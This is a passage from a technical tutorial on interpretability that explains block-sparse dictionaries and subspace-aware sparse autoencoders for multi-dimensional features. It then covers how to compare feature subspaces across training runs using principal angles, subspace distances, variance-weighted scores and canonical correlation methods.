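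Grouping can also make comparisons across runs less reliable, because each run needs its own clustering and a small change in a few cosines can split one cluster or merge two. Two SAEs may then appear to give different subspaces for a feature because the clustering was unstable, even if both represent the feature well.

### Learning blocks directly

A block dictionary avoids the grouping step by fixing the groups before training. Each of its $G$ blocks has a $d \times r$ decoder matrix $D_g$ and a code $z_g$ of $r$ numbers, and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g z_g$. Fel and colleagues propose three versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers. They differ in how they compute the code:

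$$z = \begin{cases} \Pi_k(Wx + c) & \text{(Vanilla)} \\[2pt] \Pi_k(\gamma D^\top x), \quad D_g^\top D_g = I \ \text{for every } g & \text{(Grassmannian)} \\[2pt] \mathrm{sh}_\theta(Wx + c) & \text{(Group Lasso)} \end{cases}$$

The operator $\Pi_k$ applies TopK to blocks, keeping the $k$ blocks whose codes have the largest norm $\lVert z_g \rVert_2$ and setting the rest to zero. A selected block keeps all $r$ of its coefficients, which may be negative. The norm is the natural quantity to rank by because it doesn't depend on the axes. For the activation $(3, 1, 5)$ and a block spanning the horizontal plane, the earlier pair of bases gave coordinates $(3, 1)$ and $(2.6, -1.8)$, which both have norm 3.16.

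In the Vanilla version, the encoder $W$ and the decoder are separate, and the directions in a block can be at any angle to each other. The Grassmannian version ties the encoder to the decoder and requires the directions in each block to be orthonormal. A selected block then contributes $\gamma D_g D_g^\top x$, which is the projector from the background section applied to $x$ and multiplied by one learned scale $\gamma$. The Grassmannian version is the most convenient for comparing subspaces because $D_g$ is already an orthonormal basis.

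The Group Lasso version replaces the fixed count with shrinkage:

$$\mathrm{sh}_\theta(p)_g = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\theta_g}{\lVert p_g \rVert_2},\, 0\Big)\, p_g ,$$

where $p_g$ is the part of $Wx + c$ that belongs to block $g$ and $\theta_g$ is a learned threshold. With $p_g = (3, 4)$ and $\theta_g = 1$, the norm drops from 5 to 4 and the code becomes $(2.4, 3.2)$, which points the same way as before. Shrinking each coefficient separately by 1 would give $(2, 3)$ and change the point's position within the feature. The training loss adds $\lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2$ to the reconstruction error.

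Dalili and Mahdavi's Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) is close to the Vanilla version. It has free encoder matrices $E_g$ and decoder matrices $D_g$, selects blocks by norm, and adds a penalty that limits how many dimensions each block uses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\dim} \sum_{g} \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_* .$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here measure how strongly the block passes on each of its dimensions. The penalty pushes weak dimensions towards zero, much as L1 does with weak latents.

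It also discourages splitting a feature across blocks. If two blocks each handle half of a sphere, both still need all of the sphere's dimensions, so the loss counts those dimensions twice. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, with one active block and a small enough penalty, every global minimum puts the feature in one block with exactly the right span. They do not prove this for several features at once, the case that matters in a language model.

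### How well blocks recover known features

Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers on synthetic data of the same kind, with 128 known features and four present at a time. They matched each feature to the block whose firing best predicted the feature's presence, then measured the share of the feature's variance that this block reconstructed. The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it could use as many latents for each feature as the feature had dimensions.

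Fel and colleagues also tested two other recent methods with multi-dimensional units. SMixAE passes the activation through many small "expert" networks, each with a narrow bottleneck, and keeps the experts with the largest bottleneck norms. It scored 0.71, which rose to 0.85 when they allowed negative codes and selected experts separately for each sample. A mixture of factor analyzers assumes that each activation comes from one of many low-dimensional Gaussian clouds. It scored 0.38, because an activation that is the sum of four features does not belong to any single cloud. Its learned subspaces were better than that score suggests, since picking the best-fitting subspaces and adding up their contributions raised the score to 0.88, although this procedure is inconsistent with the model's assumptions.

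The block scores probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. Fel and colleagues report the best configuration from a sweep for every method, whereas Jerpelea and Ananthram's 0.77 comes from one Grassmannian configuration on similar data. They found that the block dictionary often split a feature between two blocks, and the features it split varied with the seed. Providing exactly as many blocks as features didn't help, and allowing eight active blocks instead of four split every feature.

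The two blocks of a split feature usually end up nearly at right angles, each covering dimensions that the other misses. If run A represents a feature with one block and run B splits it between two, neither of B's blocks matches A's, although together they span the same space. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem by changing the selection rule to exclude any block whose subspace overlaps with that of a stronger block already selected. On correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered curved features from 0.77 to 0.90.

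Labels can also help. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) used outlines of objects in training images to steer each object's information into one block. Even for object categories left out of the guidance, the best single block detected 66% of the image crops containing the object, compared with 59% for a Vanilla featurizer trained with the same object losses. Two runs guided by the same labels would probably agree more, but some of that agreement would come from the labels.

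### SASA on language models

Dalili and Mahdavi's main comparison used layer 7 of GPT-2. SASA had 4,096 blocks of width 6, with 20 active per token, and the ordinary SAEs matched this with 24,576 decoder directions and 120 active latents. One test measured absorption, which happens when the latents that normally signal a feature fail to activate on some inputs and other latents represent it instead. For the first letter of a word, full absorption occurred in 8.7% of cases with SASA and 21.4% with the best ordinary SAE. This advantage depends on sparsity, since a BatchTopK SAE did slightly better than SASA with 60 active coefficients instead of 120.

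On ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours, mean absorption was 23.9% for SASA and 46.4% for the best ordinary SAE. This comparison favours SASA because it scores a whole six-dimensional block against a single latent, and a block that covers all weekdays is less likely to miss one. A fairer test gave both methods six decoder directions and used a linear classifier to identify which member of the family was present. SASA reached 86.2% and the SAE 68.9%, which suggests that SASA's blocks keep together information that an SAE spreads across latents.

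SASA gives up some reconstruction quality compared with ordinary SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi put each reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model still predicted text, on a scale where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving it unchanged. SASA scored 98.7% and the ordinary SAEs 99.6% to 99.7%, so SASA's shortfall from 100% was three to four times as large. Its blocks were also slightly harder to describe in words. Automatically generated descriptions predicted when a block would fire with 83% accuracy, compared with 86% to 88% for ordinary latents.

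A test on Mistral 7B checked whether the blocks for months and weekdays affect the model's output. Each prompt repeated a sentence but stopped before the name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Removing the weekday block's eight-dimensional subspace from the activation at "Monday" lowered the total probability of weekday names from 90.0% to 45.2%. For months, the total fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing a random subspace of the same size changed neither figure.

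In the reverse test, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun and added twice the block's average contribution at the noun's position. The probability of month names rose from 5.6% to 78.7%, and of weekday names from 5.0% to 80.1%. With vectors of the same length from other blocks or in random directions, the probability was at most 11.3%.

These effects are large and specific, but they concern only weekdays as a category. Adding one average vector moves the activation along a single direction, and the score counts every weekday equally, so the experiment doesn't show that moving within the block changes Monday to Tuesday. About half of the original probability also remains after the block is removed, so the block isn't the only thing that carries the information.

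### How many dimensions a block should have

The width $r$ is chosen before training, and reconstruction quality can't be used to choose it because wider blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues instead used description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. They counted the bits that encode which blocks are active, their coefficients, and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits that encode the dictionary.

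Blocks save the most bits in identifying which units are active. Choosing 16 active blocks from 8,192 blocks of width 4 allows $\binom{8192}{16}$ selections, so identifying one takes about 164 bits. An SAE with the same 32,768 directions and 64 active latents needs about 664 bits. Wider blocks reduce this term further but have more coefficients to transmit. For the vision model DINOv3, the Grassmannian featurizer gave the shortest descriptions at widths between 2 and 4. The best width fell as the number of blocks grew, and for the Vanilla version it was between 1 and 3. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction is reliable.

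They also measured how much of its width each block uses. If $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ are the variances of a block's code along its principal axes, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\lambda_1^2} .$$

The stable rank equals 3 if three axes have equal variance and the rest have none. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, even with blocks of width 16. This result is the basis for the claim that the model's concepts are about three-dimensional.

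However, the stable rank gives little weight to weaker axes. An axis with half the variance of the strongest counts only a quarter as much. Fel and colleagues also report an effective rank, based on the entropy of the variances. For two of their three featurizers, it was 60–66% of the width at $r = 16$, or about ten dimensions. The Group Lasso version used fewer than three dimensions.

One of their blocks shows why the measures differ. In the vision model InceptionV1, a block of width 16 represents the orientation of curves. Its contributions spread over several planes, although a circle in two dimensions could encode orientation. As the curve turns through 360 degrees, the contributions go once around the first plane, twice around the second and three times around the third. These planes hold 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Matched noise put 0.04% into each of the second and third planes,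 so they are not an artefact. If the variance is split evenly within each plane, the stable rank is about 2.3, but it takes six dimensions to hold 89% of the variance. "Two to four" is therefore better read as the number of dominant dimensions than as the full size of the subspace.

If blocks are too narrow, a feature has to occupy more than one. In Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic data, 16-dimensional features occupied 2.1 blocks of width 8 on average. On GPT-2, cutting SASA's width from 6 to 2 while keeping 120 active coefficients raised mean absorption for concept families from 23.9% to 43.4%.

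Blocks that are too wide merge separate features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single block of width 3. One SASA block on GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional space. The irreducibility tests address whether this block represents one feature for time or several, and they work as well on a block's contributions as on a cluster's.

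Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing block widths in one dictionary but could not get it to work. Blocks of width 3 have larger norms, so they were selected too often. Dividing each norm by the square root of the width made the selection favor one-dimensional blocks instead. SASA's penalty adapts the dimension only partly. In a synthetic test with blocks of width 10, it reduced the average rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still well above the correct rank of 1.

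### The decoder's span and the span in use

A block with unused dimensions has two candidate subspaces. The decoder's span contains every vector the block could contribute, and the occupied span contains the directions along which its contributions vary on real data. Suppose two runs learn blocks of width 3 that share the same plane, and each block has a third direction it hardly uses on real data. Training barely constrains the third direction, so it will probably differ between the runs. The decoder spans then agree in only two of three dimensions, although the runs found the same feature.

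To ask whether two runs found the same feature, it is therefore better to compare occupied spans. The recipe is short, and it also works for a cluster of SAE latents:

1. Collect the contributions $D_g z_g$ on all tokens where the block is active, and place them as columns of a matrix $M$.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition $M = U S V^\top$.
3. Keep the first $q$ columns of $U$, with $q$ just large enough that the squares of the first $q$ singular values make up, say, 90% of the total.

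Fel and colleagues similarly interpret their blocks by fitting principal components to the contributions, because the learned axes within a block are arbitrary. Dalili and Mahdavi used the 90% rule to check whether SASA blocks on GPT-2 share directions. Across pairs of the 500 most active blocks, the largest cosine between the two occupied spans had a median of 0.13 and exceeded 0.5 in only 0.16% of cases. Blocks within one dictionary are therefore mostly distinct, which should make it easier to find a block's counterpart in another run.

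The decoder's span is still the right subspace to use when an intervention acts on the whole span, as in the removal experiments on Mistral 7B.

Occupied spans depend on choices that must be the same in both runs. The tokens must match, since a block given only weekdays in one sample and also months in another will seem to have changed. The variance threshold matters because a block also picks up small amounts of other features that are not orthogonal to it, and a threshold near 100% would count this interference as part of the feature. Subtracting the mean also matters, because a circle in a plane that doesn't pass through the origin spans three dimensions before the subtraction and two afterwards.

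## Comparing two subspaces: principal angles and the distances built from them

Given orthonormal bases $U$ and $V$ for a feature's subspaces in runs A and B, one small matrix product and a standard decomposition give a list of angles between the subspaces. The usual distances between subspaces are all formulas in these angles, but they can suggest quite different degrees of similarity for the same pair.

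### Principal angles

Two lines through the origin meet at a single angle, but two planes in a large space need two angles to describe how they lie relative to each other. Zhu and Knyazev (2012), in *Angles between subspaces and their tangents*, trace this idea to the mathematician Camille Jordan in 1875. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, define the angles one at a time:

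1. Among all vectors of length one, take $u$ from one subspace and $v$ from the other so that their cosine $u^\top v$ is as large as possible. The angle between them is $\theta_1$.
2. Repeat the search using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen. This gives $\theta_2$.
3. Continue until the smaller subspace has no directions left.

These are the principal angles, which lie between 0 and 90 degrees and never decrease along the list. The pairs of vectors that produce them are called principal vectors.

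The running example for this section has two planes in a four-dimensional space. Run A's plane contains the first two coordinate axes, $e_1$ and $e_2$. Run B's plane has the orthonormal basis

$$v_1 = (\cos 10^\circ,\, 0,\, \sin 10^\circ,\, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0,\, \cos 60^\circ,\, 0,\, \sin 60^\circ).$$

The closest pair of directions, $e_1$ and $v_1$, are 10 degrees apart. The remaining orthogonal directions, $e_2$ and $v_2$, are 60 degrees apart. The runs therefore nearly agree on one axis of the feature and mostly disagree on the other.

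The principal vectors are also useful, because a researcher can check which tokens lie far out along the axis that the runs share, but Björck and Golub note that only the angles are always unique. If two planes coincide, both angles are zero and every direction pairs with itself, so the principal vectors do not identify particular axes within the plane.

### Computing the angles

No search is necessary, because Björck and Golub proved that the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$. The computation has three steps:

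1. Replace each set of directions with an orthonormal basis of its span.
2. Multiply to get $M = U^\top V$. For two features with four dimensions each, this is a $4 \times 4$ matrix, however large $d$ is.
3. Compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ of $M$ and set $\theta_i = \arccos \sigma_i$.

In the example, $M$ is diagonal with entries 0.985 and 0.5. Now suppose run B had learned the same plane with axes turned by 45 degrees. The matrix becomes

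$$M' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.696 & -0.696 \\ 0.354 & 0.354 \end{pmatrix}.$$

No entry reaches 0.7, so matching single directions at the usual threshold would find nothing in common. But the singular values are still 0.985 and 0.5. The same holds for any change of basis. If $Q$ and $R$ rotate or reflect the axes within the two subspaces, then

$$(UQ)^\top (VR) = Q^\top M R ,$$

and multiplying a matrix by rotations or reflections on either side leaves its singular values unchanged. The angles, and any score computed from them, therefore do not depend on the axes that a run happened to learn. In the earlier four-dimensional example, where every absolute cosine between the runs was 0.5, all four principal angles are zero.

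This works only if both bases are orthonormal, and the decoder directions in a cluster usually are not. If a plane is spanned by two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 between them, comparing it with itself without first orthonormalizing the basis gives singular values of 1.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1. No angle has a cosine of 1.9, and a cosine of 0.1 would mean an angle of 84 degrees between the plane and itself.

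Even with the first step, small changes in nearly parallel directions can greatly change the plane they span. Björck and Golub show that a small relative change $\varepsilon$ in one set of vectors can shift a principal angle by up to about $\sqrt{2}\,\kappa\,\varepsilon$ radians, where $\kappa$ is the largest singular value of the set divided by the smallest. For the pair with cosine 0.9, $\kappa$ is 4.4, and a 1% change can shift an angle by 3.5 degrees. For a pair with cosine 0.99, the same change can shift it by 11 degrees. Two SAEs that cover a plane with nearly parallel latents may therefore appear to disagree because of small differences in those latents.

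Small angles are also hard to recover accurately from their cosines, because the cosine of a small angle $\theta$ is about $1 - \theta^2/2$, which can round to 1. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that in double precision, the cosines of angles below about $10^{-8}$ radians typically came out equal. Angles that small don't matter for features, but lower precision can cause real errors. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural network training, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 0.004 apart, so rounding $M$ to this format can turn angles of up to about 3.6 degrees into zero.

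The remedy is to compute sines instead. Björck and Golub subtract from $V$ its projection onto the other subspace,

$$G = V - U(U^\top V),$$

and show that the singular values of $G$ are the sines of the principal angles when $V$ spans the smaller subspace or the two have equal dimensions. Near zero, $\sin\theta$ is about equal to $\theta$, so small angles survive rounding. The sine is flat near 90 degrees, though, and loses accuracy there. Knyazev and Argentati (2002), in *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product*, therefore combine the two methods.

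The `subspace_angles` function in the Python library SciPy follows Knyazev and Argentati. It returns all the angles, largest first, whereas the equivalents in MATLAB and Octave return only the largest. In SciPy's source code from February 2024, the function switches between sines and cosines at 45 degrees but applies the switch in the wrong order, so if one angle is tiny and the other is large, it computes the tiny one from its cosine. In double precision, this is harmless for comparing features.

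The same SciPy code drops a direction only if its strength is at the level of rounding error, so in double precision, an axis a million times weaker than the strongest one still counts as a full dimension. Researchers therefore have to decide which axes belong to the feature before they call the function, for example with the 90% rule for occupied spans.

### Turning the angles into one number

Matching thousands of features requires a single score per pair. For two subspaces of equal dimension $k$ with projectors $P_U = UU^\top$ and $P_V = VV^\top$, four summaries cover most needs:

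$$\begin{aligned}
\text{overlap score} &= \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2 \\
\text{chordal distance} &= \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\lVert P_U - P_V \rVert_F \\
\text{geodesic distance} &= \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i^2\Big)^{1/2} \\
\text{largest-angle distance} &= \sin\theta_k = \lVert P_U - P_V \rVert_2
\end{aligned}$$

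The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The spectral norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

The overlap score is the average share of squared length that remains after projection from one subspace onto the other. For the planes at 10 and 60 degrees, it is $(0.97 + 0.25)/2 = 0.61$. If run B's points lie evenly around a circle in its plane, projecting them onto run A's plane keeps 61% of their squared length on average, but the share ranges from 97% along one axis to 25% along the other. The score can be computed without singular values by dividing the sum of the squared entries of $M$ by $k$.

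The chordal distance contains the same information. Because a projector multiplied by itself is unchanged and the diagonal entries of a $k$-dimensional projector sum to $k$,

$$\lVert P_U - P_V \rVert_F^2 = 2k - 2\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2 = 2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sin^2\theta_i .$$

The squared chordal distance is therefore $k(1 - \text{overlap score})$. In the example, it is $2 \times 0.39 = 0.78$, so the distance is 0.88.

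The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path from one plane to the other through the space of all planes. With the angles in radians, it is $\sqrt{0.17^2 + 1.05^2} = 1.06$. The largest-angle distance depends only on the largest angle and equals $\sin 60^\circ = 0.87$.

Names for these distances vary between fields. In *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions*, Ye and Lim (2014) call $\sin\theta_k$ the projection distance, while other authors use that name for the chordal distance, so a reported "projection distance" is ambiguous without its formula.

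Ye and Lim list several other distances, including some based on the product of the cosines. One of these, the Martin distance, is infinite if any angle is 90 degrees, even if all the others are zero. They also state a theorem that if a distance between subspaces of equal dimension does not change when both undergo the same rotation, it must be a function of the principal angles. Any new distance of this kind can therefore only combine those angles differently. The theorem considers only the same rotation applied to both subspaces, so it does not remove the need to align the activation spaces of networks with different seeds.

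### What each number hides

Different sets of angles can produce the same score. The table compares the running example with three other pairs of planes.

| Principal angles | Overlap score | Chordal distance | Geodesic distance (radians) | Largest-angle distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and 60° | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 38.6° and 38.6° | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 60° and 60° | 0.25 | 1.22 | 1.48 | 0.87 |
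| 0° and 90° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

The overlap score doesn't reliably show whether the runs share a particular axis. It can be 0.61 both for two planes that nearly share a line and for two planes in which every direction is 38.6 degrees from the other plane. The chordal distance has the same problem. It also grows with the number of dimensions, so the same value can mean different levels of agreement for features with different numbers of dimensions. A distance of 0.88 corresponds to an overlap of 0.61 for two planes but 0.95 for two 16-dimensional subspaces.

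The largest-angle distance can be misleading about partial agreement. If the largest angle between two planes is 60 degrees, the distance is 0.87 whether the other angle is 10 or 60 degrees. The problem gets worse in higher dimensions. If two 16-dimensional subspaces share 15 dimensions and their remaining axes are at right angles, the largest-angle distance is 1, the same as for two orthogonal subspaces, while the overlap score is 0.94. *On a randomized small-block Lanczos method for large-scale null space computations* (2024) notes that a few small angles are enough to show that two subspaces nearly share a smaller common subspace, even if the largest angle is large.

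But the largest angle is what matters when using one run's subspace in place of the other's. Suppose a researcher removes the feature from an activation $x$ by subtracting its projection onto the subspace. The two runs' edited activations differ by $(P_U - P_V)x$, which in the example can be up to 0.87 times the length of $x$. The overlap score of 0.61 does not give this worst-case limit.

The geodesic and chordal distances can rank pairs of subspaces differently. Two planes with principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees are closer than two planes with angles of 60 and 60 by chordal distance, but further apart by geodesic distance. For features, the chordal ranking seems more sensible, because sharing one exact axis is a real form of agreement. The geodesic distance is also more sensitive to changes at large angles. Moving one angle from 80 to 90 degrees adds 0.52 to the squared geodesic distance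 but only 0.03 to the squared chordal distance. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so the geodesic distance gives a lot of weight to differences that are mostly chance. It is better suited to averaging subspaces or moving smoothly between them than to deciding whether they match.

### Subspaces of different dimensions

Two runs often return subspaces of different dimensions for what may be the same feature. For example, the 90% rule might keep two axes in one run and three in the other. The number of principal angles equals the dimension of the smaller subspace, so the angles do not account for the extra directions in the larger one.

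Ye and Lim's main result concerns this case. Let A have dimension $k$ and B a larger dimension $l$. One could define their distance by finding the $k$-dimensional subspace inside B that is closest to A. One could also find the $l$-dimensional subspace containing A that is closest to B. Ye and Lim prove that both definitions give the same number, which for the geodesic distance is

$$\delta(A, B) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

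The same holds for the chordal and largest-angle distances.

This number measures containment rather than equality. If A lies inside B, every angle is zero, so the distance is zero and the overlap score, normalised by the smaller dimension, is 1. Every feature lies inside the full activation space, so it would match that space perfectly.

Containment also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that going through a third point can't make a path shorter. For example, two lines at right angles are each at distance zero from the plane that contains them, but are as far apart as two lines can be. When researchers link matches across many runs into groups, one wide block can therefore join unrelated features.

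To get a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, Ye and Lim treat every missing dimension as an angle of 90 degrees. The chordal distance becomes

$$\Big(\lvert k - l \rvert + \sum_{i=1}^{\min(k,l)} \sin^2\theta_i\Big)^{1/2}.$$

If we add a fifth coordinate to the running example and include that axis in run B's subspace, the angles stay at 10 and 60 degrees and the overlap score stays at 0.61. But the extended chordal distance rises from 0.88 to 1.33, and the extended geodesic distance rises from 1.06 to 1.90. The extended largest-angle distance is not useful because it equals 1 for any two subspaces of different dimensions.

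A penalty for unequal dimensions is not always desirable, because one run may have found the feature plus a stray direction. It is more informative to divide the total squared cosine by each dimension in turn:

$$\frac{\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2}{k} \quad \text{(share of A inside B)}, \qquad \frac{\lVert U^\top V \rVert_F^2}{l} \quad \text{(share of B inside A)}.$$

In the extended example, these shares are 0.61 and 0.41. Having both shares is especially useful when one run splits a feature, as the block dictionaries of Jerpelea and Ananthram often did. Suppose run A has a four-dimensional block, and run B covers the same subspace with two orthogonal two-dimensional blocks. Each of run B's blocks lies entirely inside run A's block but covers only two of its four dimensions. The shares of 1 and 0.5 show this split, whereas from the overlap score of 1 alone, run A's block would appear to have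 two perfect matches.

### Weighting directions by variance

All these scores treat every direction in a subspace equally, although a feature may vary a lot along one axis and hardly at all along another. Gerasimov and colleagues use a score that takes this into account. It combines a projector $P$ from one run with a matrix $X$ of vectors from the other:

$$\frac{\lVert P X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} .$$

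This is the share of the squared length of $X$ that lies inside the other run's subspace. It is directed, because swapping the runs generally changes the value.

The singular value decomposition of $X$ shows how the weighting works. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be its principal axes in activation space, and let $p_j$ be the share of squared length along axis $j$, so that the shares sum to one. Then

$$\frac{\lVert P X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} = \sum_j p_j \, \lVert P x_j \rVert_2^2 ,$$

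where $\lVert P x_j \rVert_2^2$ is the squared cosine of the angle between axis $j$ and the other run's subspace. If all the shares are equal, the result is the unweighted share of one subspace inside the other.

In the running example, suppose 90% of the variance in run B lies along $v_1$, which is 10 degrees from run A's plane, and 10% along $v_2$, which is 60 degrees from it. The directed score is $0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.90$. Swapping the two variances lowers the directed score to 0.32, but the overlap score stays at 0.61 because the planes have not moved.

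The meaning of the weights depends on what $X$ contains. Gerasimov and colleagues filled it with unit-length decoder directions and took $P$ from the $r$ strongest singular directions of the corresponding set in another run. An axis then has a large weight if many decoder directions point along it, even if their latents rarely fire. For a single feature, it makes more sense to fill $X$ with the contributions $D_g z_g$ on real tokens, so that the weights reflect how much the feature varies along each axis.

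The score should also be compared with its maximum, because no $r$-dimensional subspace can capture more of $X$ than the $r$ strongest singular directions of $X$. If those capture 80%, another run can score at most 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore plot the score between runs beside the score within a run for each $r$. When $r$ reaches $d$, both scores equal 1 whatever the runs have learned. For smaller $r$, a random subspace still captures about $r/d$ of $X$ on average.

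Weighting by variance helps when the weak axes are noise. The two width-3 blocks from earlier share a plane but differ in their third directions, which they barely use. If those directions are at right angles, the overlap score between the decoder spans is 0.67. If only 1% of the variance lies along the third direction, the directed score is 0.99, which better reflects that both runs found the feature. The directed score doesn't require a variance threshold for $X$, although the subspace that defines $P$ still needs one.

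The drawback is that missing an axis completely lowers the score by no more than that axis's share of the variance, even if the axis carries the information of interest. In the weekday cluster, for example, the first principal component tracks intensity rather than the day. If it held 80% of the variance, another run could score 0.8 by sharing only that axis, with none of the circle that separates Monday from Tuesday.

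Large activations can make this much worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies language models in which a few coordinates take extremely large values on certain tokens. In the middle layers, this can put up to 99.9% of the activation variance along one principal component. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained. These are reconstruction scores, but the same arithmetic applies to a directed score between runs. If one axis holds a share $w$ of the variance and both runs represent it perfectly, the reported error is $1 - w$ times the error on the remaining variance.

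The low-variance directions can still matter to the model. For the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant component. Across four models, the resulting increase in prediction loss averaged 88% to 100% of the increase from removing the whole contribution.

One remedy is to remove a dominant axis from both runs' data before computing the subspaces. Another is to list $\lVert P x_j \rVert_2^2$ for each axis next to its share of the variance. In the example with shares of 90% and 10%, the list would contain 0.97 and 0.25, making the poor agreement on the weaker axis obvious. The angles cannot determine whether that axis belongs to the feature or is noise.

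### Choosing a score

For a few features, researchers can report all the principal angles and both dimensions. For matching many features, the overlap score is a good default, provided they divide by each dimension in turn when the dimensions differ. The largest-angle distance is the right measure for a claim that one run's subspace can replace the other's in an intervention. If weak axes are likely to be noise, it is better to report the directed score in both directions and the squared cosine for every axis the claim depends on.

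## Comparing what features do on data: canonical correlation and its variants

Two blocks can span the same subspace and still represent different things. For example, one SASA block on GPT-2 holds both days and months, but another dictionary might have separate blocks for days and months with much the same span. The angles between decoder spans would not reveal this difference because they do not depend on which tokens activate a block. The angles are also undefined if the runs come from two networks with no common activation space. Comparing the blocks' codes on a shared set of inputs avoids both problems.

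### Canonical correlations are principal angles between data columns

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares one block from each run using their codes on the same $n$ inputs. (From here on, $n$ counts inputs, not latents.) The codes form matrices $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, each with $n$ rows, and with $q_A$ and $q_B$ columns respectively. After subtracting each column's mean, CCA finds weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ that maximize the correlation between the weighted sums $Z_A w_A$ and $Z_B w_B$. This maximum is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. CCA then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller block has no dimensions left.

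Björck and Golub's definition of principal angles describes the same search in a different space. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, treat each unit of a network as a vector with one entry per input, and a layer as the subspace that these vectors span. For two centred columns $a$ and $b$ in this $n$-dimensional space,

$$\mathrm{corr}(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

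which is the cosine of the angle between them. The canonical correlations are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the column spans of $Z_A$ and $Z_B$. As before, they are the singular values of $Q_A^\top Q_B$, where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are orthonormal bases for the columns. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write the mean squared canonical correlation as

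$$\frac{1}{q_{\min}} \sum_i \rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2}{q_{\min}},$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the smaller of the two dimensions. This is the overlap score from the previous section, with data columns in place of decoder directions.

Multiplying $Z_A$ by any invertible matrix doesn't change the span of its columns, so the correlations stay the same. CCA is therefore unaffected by rotating, stretching or skewing the axes within a block. It also gives the same result for the code $z_g$ and the contribution $D_g z_g$, as long as the block's decoder directions are linearly independent.

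Two blocks that represent different features can still have high canonical correlations, because the features can vary together. Suppose one block places the twelve months evenly around a circle, and another places each season at the position of its middle month. On text that names each month equally often, both canonical correlations between the blocks are 0.91. Within one network, comparing the decoder spans could help tell these blocks apart. Between networks, telling them apart requires inputs where one concept appears without the other, such as sentences that name a season but no month.

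### Giving less weight to weak directions

CCA weights every dimension equally, even those that explain little of the variance. This seems to be a mistake for whole layers of a network. Raghu and colleagues trained image classifiers and found that 25 well-chosen directions of a 512-neuron layer gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first reduces each run's data to the principal components that explain 99% of the variance, then applies CCA and averages the correlations.

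Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many canonical correlations with the final network kept changing after the network's performance had levelled off. Directions that settled early in training stayed put, while the others kept drifting, so the authors took the drifting ones to be noise. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all the directions but replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

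$$\text{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert h_i^\top x_j \rvert ,$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of run A's data and $h_i$ is run A's $i$-th canonical variable $Z_A w_A$, scaled to length one. The weights come from one run only, so swapping the runs can change the result.

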